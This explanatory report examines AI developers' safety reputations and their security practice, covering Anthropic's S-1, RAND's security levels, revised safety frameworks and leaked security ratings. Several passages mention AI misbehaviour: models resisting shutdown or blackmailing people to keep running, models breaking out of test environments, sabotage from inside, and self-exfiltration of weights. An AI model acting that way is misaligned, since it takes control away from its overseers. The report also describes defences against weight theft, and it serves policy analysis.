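# Safety Reputation and Security Practice in AI Companies

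## What is a safety brand, and why does it raise expectations about security?

Some companies that build advanced AI also warn the public that AI is dangerous, and a few have a safety brand, meaning a public identity as a company that takes more care over those dangers than its rivals do. Operational security is the everyday protection of a company's models, code, documents, accounts and test systems against theft, leaks and misuse. A company can be good at one and mediocre at the other. But outsiders can see the brand and very little of the security, so they tend to judge the security by the brand.

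Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the best-known safety brand in the industry, and in 2026 it had to tell investors how that brand could fail. It did so in its S-1, the registration statement a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the US public. The filing became public on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

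In the filing, Anthropic warned that its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage the safety risks of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that, when discussing its disputes with the US government, the company also listed reputational harm such as "negative perceptions among existing and prospective customers, partners, employees, and investors". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic expects some customers might delay or cancel purchases over the dispute, or ask for extra protections in their contracts. Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could hurt the whole industry's reputation.

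Lawyers include many of these warnings because a company can be liable for a risk it left out. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic regards its reputation as a commercial asset, but it doesn't reliably show how many customers would leave after a lapse.

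### What the brand earns

In late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows how much customers were drawn by Anthropic's safety reputation and how much by a product designed for business use. Amodei also has an obvious interest in his explanation.

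The brand attracts recruits through Anthropic's founding story. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left to build what Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* calls "a safety-first company from the ground up". That story appeals to researchers who fear the technology but still want to work on it. Anthropic gives employees a special class of voting share, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, which suggests that such people did join.

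Anthropic told investors the same story in its S-1. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to prospective shareholders, and the company presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's claim to a "different approach from that of a typical company". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

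The brand has both helped and hurt companies in their dealings with governments. A developer known for care can expect officials to listen to it when they write rules. But in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War (the Pentagon) then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

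Anthropic's rivals have emphasized other things. OpenAI began as a non-profit with the declared aim of making AI benefit humanity. In December 2023, three months after Anthropic, it published its first safety framework, a policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability. OpenAI therefore has a safety brand too, though it is also known for ChatGPT. Google, an old and very large technology company, has spoken of responsible AI. Meta made its name in AI largely by letting anyone download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so nobody needs to steal them. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns, has promoted itself more as seeking truth than as guarding against danger. One crude sign of the difference is that Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages of its S-1 to risk factors, while SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250.

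### Safety and security

Safety means that a model does no harm. Security means that nobody steals, leaks or misuses the model or the company's other secrets. Anthropic warns of both kinds of failure in its S-1, and either can happen without the other. In the examples CBS News took from the filing, Anthropic warns of a safety failure in which a model might resist being shut down, or even blackmail people to keep itself running. It also warns of a security failure in which someone might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity to reach its proprietary information.

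Misuse is both a safety and a security problem. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets around the world, and that the group succeeded in a few cases. The model did harm, which is a safety failure, because hostile users had access to it, which is a security matter.

Safety depends on security because most safeguards work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. There, the developer can screen requests with automated classifiers (programs that look for dangerous content), monitor accounts, and shut out customers who break its rules. Somebody who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without any of these safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, explains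 that the thief would need little else. One requirement is the model's architecture (its structure before training), which a thief might work out from the weights. The other is computing power, which the paper priced at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training the same kind of model from scratch costs far more. The paper cites reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

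The theft of a model is also permanent, because a company cannot switch off a stolen copy in somebody else's data centre. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could do this because it controlled all the copies its customers used.

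Security now also depends on safety, because an unsafe model with broad access to a company's systems is somewhat like an untrustworthy employee with the same access. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and Nolan quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems".

### Four kinds of lapse

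A lapse is any failure of operational security that becomes known. The least dramatic kind is accidental exposure, in which someone inside the company leaves a draft, file or database where outsiders can find it. Because there is no attacker, the exposure is hard to blame on anything except carelessness.

Unauthorised access means entering a system or an account without permission. An intruder can do damage without copying anything. Intruders who broke into Google, in an attack that became public in 2010, were able to alter the company's source code. RAND cites that case, along with breaches at Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies, to show that even organisations that invest heavily in security suffer severe breaches. An intrusion is therefore weaker evidence of negligence than an exposure.

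Stealing a model's weights defeats its safeguards altogether. In 2024, RAND researchers counted at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were developed by Meta and the French company Mistral. Whoever obtains the weights can do much the same things with them whether an outsider stole them or an insider passed them on.

Containment failure is the newest kind of security failure. It occurs when a model under test or in training breaks into outside systems that it was not supposed to reach. In July 2026 Anthropic said that one of its most powerful models had breached a system during safety testing, shortly after an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment, as International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reported. Such an incident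 is awkward for a company with a safety brand because the model misbehaved and the company failed to contain it.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a company's security is good depends on which attackers it has to keep out. To develop RAND's security scale, Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff from AI companies and government specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything that SL1 and SL2 require. They cover only the theft of model weights.

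| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: individual hackers, and capable groups that make an untargeted or low-priority attempt | Weights only on servers, external security reviews, regular training |
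| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
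| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The researchers define a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely thwart" its class of attacker, but say only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. SL2 leaves out insiders, though the researchers call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The step from SL3 to SL4, where the attacker changes from a criminal to a state, matters most for the argument about AI companies. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, said that protection against a highly capable state would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all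 of which could slow the development of new models. In December 2026 the Financial Times placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which noted that Reuters could not verify the report.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were far apart on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND's researchers describe the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2024 they judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a parallel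 five-level scale for research know-how, which is harder to guard than weights because a brief conversation can give it away.

### Why outsiders go by reputation

A business can test whether a model writes good code by using it for a week, but it has no similar way to test the developer's security. Security is close to what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after the purchase. A year without news of a breach is weak evidence of good security. RAND's researchers point out that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The developer also cannot publish a full account of its defences without helping attackers.

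Buyers therefore look for visible signs, and a sign informs them only if it costs a careless company more than it costs a careful one. Suppose that a company gains a benefit B when customers believe it to be careful. Showing the sign costs a careful company c and a careless one C. The sign separates the two when

c ≤ B < C,

because then the careful company finds it worth showing and the careless one does not. Take an outside inspection, with invented figures. B is $50 million; the careful company pays $5 million for the inspection, and the careless one would have to spend $80 million on rebuilding its systems before it could pass. Only the careful company will apply, so a pass means something. If the inspector is lenient and the careless company can get through for $6 million, both will apply and the pass tells customers nothing. A press release about the importance of security costs each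 of them next to nothing and is worth about as much.

Parts of Anthropic's safety brand have cost it money. It gave up federal business, and risked more, over the terms on which the military could use its models, which a company that cared only about revenue would have been unlikely to do. This suggests that Anthropic is willing to restrict how its models are used, but it is little evidence that staff protect documents or that test environments are secure. Customers who expect good security because of the safety brand are also assuming that the organisation is careful in general.

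That assumption has some basis. A company that believes its models could be catastrophic in the wrong hands has a reason to guard them beyond protecting its trade secrets. Customers can also hold it to its own words. A developer that tells investors its technology may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" implies that the technology needs protection to match those risks. Customers can expect less of a competitor that describes its models as ordinary software. This is the main reason a safety brand raises expectations about security, even where the company has made no specific promises.

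Good intentions do not remove a company's incentives to underinvest in security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies have too little incentive to invest in security, since much of the harm from a breach falls on others. For example, a foreign state could hide a way into a company's systems for use in a future war without affecting the company's peacetime profits. A company that spends heavily on security is also at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. Anthropic faces this competitive pressure as much as any company. By thezvi's reading of its S-1, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

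A reputation for care can also reassure customers because a company that has a valuable one stands to lose more from a lapse, so they may reason that it will try harder to avoid one. This reasoning holds only for lapses that become known. Exposed databases tend to come to light, as do cases where a model breaks into a stranger's systems. But a state that copies a set of weights has every reason to keep quiet about it, so the brand gives a company the least incentive to prevent this kind of theft, even though it would do the most harm.

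## What have AI companies promised about security, and how have the promises changed?

AI companies have made security promises both to governments and in their own publications, including safety frameworks and web pages that describe their practices. The promises have become more detailed since 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also rewritten theirs to give themselves more flexibility.

### The promises to governments

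In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Two of the commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), concern security. The companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They said they would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". They also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through new bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounties.

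These commitments left companies a lot of room. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September signatories, the White House changed this threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also promised an insider-threat programme only as good as the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets, so a company that was careless with its trade secrets could be equally careless with its weights and still comply. Nobody specified which attackers an "appropriately secure" environment should keep out.

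*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, because the commitments gave no "decidable criteria" for whether a company had done enough. Three indicators covered the security of model weights: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on access. Companies averaged 17% on these three. But the scores counted only what companies had published about themselves, and the companies had never promised to publish this information.

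At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted a second set of commitments. More had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House wording on weights almost exactly. The new commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each organisation's framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the organisation would keep risks below them, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". In the extreme case, the organisation would not develop or deploy the model at all.

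The signatories also agreed to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They would share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The exception matters especially for security, because full disclosure would help attackers. The Seoul commitments let each company decide what robust security meant and keep much of the evidence from the public.

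### What the safety frameworks require

A safety framework is more specific because the company ties each safeguard to a trigger, usually a dangerous capability that a model might acquire. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of the version it describes.

| Company and version | Trigger | Security promised | Attacker it should stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
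| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures | "Most attackers" who try to steal the weights | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and a trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard; at "Critical", a halt to development until OpenAI has set a standard for that level | No RAND level set | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
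| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level", for example in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | RAND levels, from SL2 for help with weapons to SL4 for automated AI research | The attackers RAND assigns to each level | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model could significantly help with, or uniquely enable, a catastrophic attack | Access for a small group only, and protection against hacking and theft | Not specified | Senior management |
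| xAI, August 2025 | None; a general standard | Security good enough to prevent theft of critical model information | A motivated attacker that is not a state | xAI |

Google DeepMind described attackers most precisely, by using RAND's scale, but it presented the levels as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that one company's security benefits society less if its competitors' models are easy to steal. xAI described its attacker in a few words and left out states, the attackers that most worry security specialists. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

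At all five companies, insiders decide whether the security is good enough, and they are often the same people who want to release the model. Anthropic has gone furthest in involving others. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the risks rivals' models already pose.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI revised their promises

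Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This promise was unusually strong because it did not depend on what competitors did.

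In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy to specify the result its ASL-3 safeguards should achieve and leave the choice of measures open. It also clarified that ASL-3 should stop attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but did not have to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. For the lower level, ASL-2, Anthropic dropped a commitment to guard against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. It reasoned that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need this protection.

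At the same time, Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key. The company would plant fake weights to detect intruders, search its offices for listening devices and hire outside testers to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. These plans were much more concrete than any commitment the White House had obtained, but Anthropic described them as non-binding.

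The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the old policy covered "containment", including the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems, while the new one covered only security against theft. It concedes that containment had not really applied at ASL-3 anyway. Still, the narrower wording gave less attention to a danger that became familiar in 2026, when models broke out of their test environments.

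#### The insider exception of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the policy again. ASL-3 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4.

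Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the change log in which the company gave its reasons. The weapons threat that triggered ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's restrictions on almost any request, than from theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so they did not change the risk much. The other trigger was a model able to automate AI research. The main danger in that case was that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside, which required no theft.

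Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He also doubted that the change was small. The policy counted insiders as "sophisticated" if they had access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders did not know how many employees had such access. At an AI company, it could be a large share of the technical staff.

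Greenblatt's objection is stronger than Anthropic's defence on one point. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, so it is only mildly reassuring that few employees could do it. Jailbreaks may well be the more likely route, but that is a reason to work on them first, not to stop promising protection against insiders. Still, a narrower promise does not prove weaker practice. Several controls on Anthropic's 2024 list were aimed at insiders, and nothing in the change log indicates that Anthropic removed them. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the old wording on 22 May, though the timing of the change gives some reason to doubt it.

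#### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, changed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

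The split between Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans has a large effect on security. It recommends that the industry adopt protection roughly at RAND's SL4, the first level meant to defend against leading states, once models can either replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons or automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. For automated research, it plans experimental security projects and close monitoring of its own development work.

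Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Earlier versions of the policy had also warned that Anthropic might abandon key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, so people who read the old policy as unconditional were mistaken. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

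The argument applies better to pausing than to security. A company that pauses falls behind, and its rivals benefit directly. Protecting weights better also costs money and slows researchers down, but it keeps rivals and hostile states from getting a free copy of the model, which benefits the company whatever its competitors do. The argument does apply to the most burdensome measures, such as cutting research systems off from outside networks, because these could slow a company enough to weaken its competitive position.

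Some firm promises remain. Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead with a very capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also promised to delay if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. But Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions apply, and it expects that it often won't know enough to be sure.

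Anthropic replaced its old unilateral promise with two public documents. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". The second is a risk report, published every three to six months, on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what it describes there or to report noteworthy changes. It can therefore relax a safeguard without breaking this promise, as long as it reports the change. It says only that it "should make a strong attempt" to avoid lasting changes that significantly raise the risk.

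In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that he saw nothing in the plan likely to bind Anthropic in an important way, and that he expected the company mostly to do what it believed was right. He approved of the mention of SL4 and of the stance on insiders, which he read as a requirement to protect against them. The recommendation on insiders is strict, in that even the chief executive should be unable to get around the rules on using the company's models. But the July 2026 text includes it only among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself promises to monitor insiders, both human and AI.

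#### The roadmap so far

Dated goals let outsiders see when a company changes its mind. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of starting one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April, and it had started two by 2 April. One was a small-scale mock-up of its research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. The first phase, an inventory of the parts needed and a cost estimate, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September, saying it wanted the staff for more urgent improvements. It also said early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

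In October Anthropic graded the project as "broadly achieved". It had built prototype environments and measured how much they slowed work down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also reported that it had not concentrated on physical protection, which was part of the original goal. The old wording is still available in Anthropic's *Previous goals*. The second project was to develop a way to check that an output comes from a particular set of weights and not from a tampered copy. Anthropic reported that this project fully succeeded.

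Anthropic's largest remaining security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends SL4 to the industry once models can do this. If both dates hold, its models will reach that point some months before it meets its security goal, and it has not said that the improvements will bring it to SL4.

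#### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's promise was less specific from the start, so it had less to withdraw. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised to harden its security by the time a model reached "high" risk, so that nobody could get around its safeguards by stealing the model. In April 2025, it still tied stronger security to high capability and described the kinds of controls it had in mind, including access management and independent audits.

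OpenAI also added an escape clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic adopted much the same reasoning ten months later. But while OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements after a competitor had acted, Anthropic moved its most demanding requirements out of its own commitments in advance.

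### What makes a promise testable

A security promise is testable if an outsider could find out that the company had broken it. The promise must specify an attacker, an asset, a date, and the kind of evidence that will settle whether the company kept it. "We take security seriously" specifies none of these. A company could instead promise that by 1 July an independent team with the skills and budget of a criminal syndicate will have spent three months trying to copy the weights of its best model, and that the team will publish whether it succeeded. Customers could learn something from this promise because it could fail publicly. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would be sufficient, and they suggest that companies report on their progress after six months.

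The table applies the test to the main promises. "On trigger" means the promise takes effect when the company decides that a model has reached the relevant capability.

| Promise | Attacker | Asset | Date | Public evidence promised | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: protect weights | Vague | Yes | At once | No | No |
| White House: reward reports of flaws | Not needed | Yes | At once | The programme itself | Yes |
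| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | The document itself | Yes |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security, as of May 2025 | Yes, with exclusions | Yes | On trigger | Company's own summary | Partly |
| Anthropic: hardening goal | Vague | Yes | 1 July 2027 | Company's own grade | Partly |
| Anthropic: regular risk reports | Not needed | Not needed | Every 3–6 months | The report itself | Yes |
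| OpenAI: "High" security standard | Vague | Yes | On trigger | Limited | No |
| Google DeepMind: RAND levels | Yes | Yes | On trigger | No | Partly |
| Meta: protection against theft | No | Yes | On trigger | No | No |
| xAI: protection from non-state attackers | Yes | Yes | At once | No | Partly |

The promises that pass all commit a company to publishing something or setting up a public programme. No promise to keep attackers out passes completely, usually because there is too little evidence that the company kept it. A successful theft could show that such a promise was false, but a company can fall short of its security standard without anyone noticing until someone exploits the weakness.

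Outside review could supply the missing evidence, and Anthropic has promised some. It will commission a yearly check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether they worked. It must obtain an external review of all or part of a risk report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review can stay private. It must also obtain an external review, with published findings, when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The company shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

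Ordinary descriptions of current practice can be easier to test than formal commitments. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that its models "are protected by two-party controls", with access checks for each user and multifactor login. One case of a person reaching a model alone would contradict that. Anthropic also became more exact about its vendors. In August 2025 it mentioned only "inspection and control measures", but a year later it said that vendors holding its data must undergo independent security audits, which a customer could ask to see. Over the same period it loosened its statement that outside evaluations of its models used settings that store no data. It now says that they do so "when eligible".

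## How well do the companies protect their models, as far as outsiders can tell?

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably keep most criminals from stealing their model weights, but probably could not stop a determined attempt by a leading state. The public evidence supports little more than that, and much of it comes from anonymous sources or the companies themselves. Outsiders know even less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

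### The leaked ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. At SL3, a developer can likely stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, but not leading states. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta does include a response from Anthropic, which neither confirmed nor disputed the rating but said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments.

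Brianna Rosen, a former US official who has studied the companies' security practices, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state as capable as China. The labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations for the National Security Agency (NSA) and served as a deputy national security adviser. *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Rosen now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and that security specialists blame the shortfall on cost, competition and a lack of government involvement.

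Rosen's judgement is more informative than Neuberger's, because Neuberger was talking about what the companies ought to do and didn't say what level of security they had reached. But Rosen may have drawn on the same assessments as the newspaper's sources, so her judgement may not be independent confirmation.

"At or just below" SL3 could also cover very different degrees of protection. Because RAND's levels are cumulative, a company that meets every SL3 requirement except one is formally at SL2. The missing requirement might be minor, or it might be the one that prevents a single employee from copying the weights without anyone else's approval. The assessments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which it is. Gupta writes that the companies' protections can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. That fairly describes SL3, but it may overstate the protections of a company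 below it.

The rating covers only weights, and AI companies now have other secrets that a state might want. In the same week, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. According to 聯合新聞網, the NSA is concerned that a hostile state could decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data if it stole these discoveries or made the same ones itself.

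### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic had already conceded the most important part of the Financial Times' story in its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report has an appendix on the security of Anthropic's weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the appendix. Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 protections should stop, along with states that can chain together several "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. It added that no leading developer, itself included, could currently stop these attackers. According to Gupta, it also said it was investing in stronger safeguards.

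This is good evidence that Anthropic is below SL4, the first level meant to stop leading states, because a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The claim that no other company does better is weaker evidence, because Anthropic is unlikely to know its rivals' defences in detail and a failing looks less serious when everyone shares it. The Financial Times' sources support the claim for OpenAI, but they did not rate Google.

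Anthropic's exclusion of insiders may also explain how it could be just below SL3. If "sophisticated" still covers everyone with access to systems that process weights, as it did in 2025, Anthropic does not promise to stop a disgruntled engineer with such access, but RAND expects an SL3 company to do so. Anthropic could then fall short of SL3 even if its defences against outside criminals were as good as it claims.

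#### The ten controls

The appendix lists ten controls. Several make a stolen password less useful. Staff must use a physical security key and an authorised device to log in, and those with the most powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Other controls limit what someone can do once inside. Two people must approve access to weights, computers run only programs on an approved list, and Anthropic divides its network so that an intruder in one part cannot move freely into the next. The company also restricts where its cloud data can be stored and monitors centrally for unusual activity.

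The remaining control is a cap on how fast data can leave, which works because weights are very large files. If a file has size S and data can leave at rate r, copying it out takes

t = S / r.

Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte. An intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them out in about two and a quarter hours, perhaps overnight. At 10 megabits per second, the theft would take just over nine days, giving the security team that long to notice it. These figures are invented, and Anthropic's real bandwidth limits are not public.

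Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not identify the six. It has a good reason, since a list of exceptions would help an attacker. But outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether any of the exceptions apply to the two-party controls that Anthropic described publicly in July 2026.

Several of these controls were in Anthropic's non-binding plans of October 2024, which suggests that the company carried out at least part of them. The fake weights and the searches for listening devices are not among the ten controls, but Anthropic may have left them off a short list.

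#### Why the same defences may protect less over time

Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect, for reasons that rud.is finds plausible and not unique to the company. As it rents more computing power from more providers, some with less mature security than others, attackers have more targets. AI models are also improving faster than defences, so attackers who use them will become more capable. And as Anthropic closes off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, for example by verifying customers more strictly and making distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

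So a company that only maintains its defences will become easier to steal from. Anthropic had said something similar about its own standards in an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

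Those models came quickly. In the August report, Anthropic described an internal model, Model 2, which it considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company told Axios this was one of many exploratory versions it did not intend to release. Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but a thief could still steal the weights and would have more reason to want them.

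#### Theft by the model itself

RAND's five classes of attacker are all human. Anthropic also has to consider self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Its August report lists this as one of eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect such an attempt and limit the damage.

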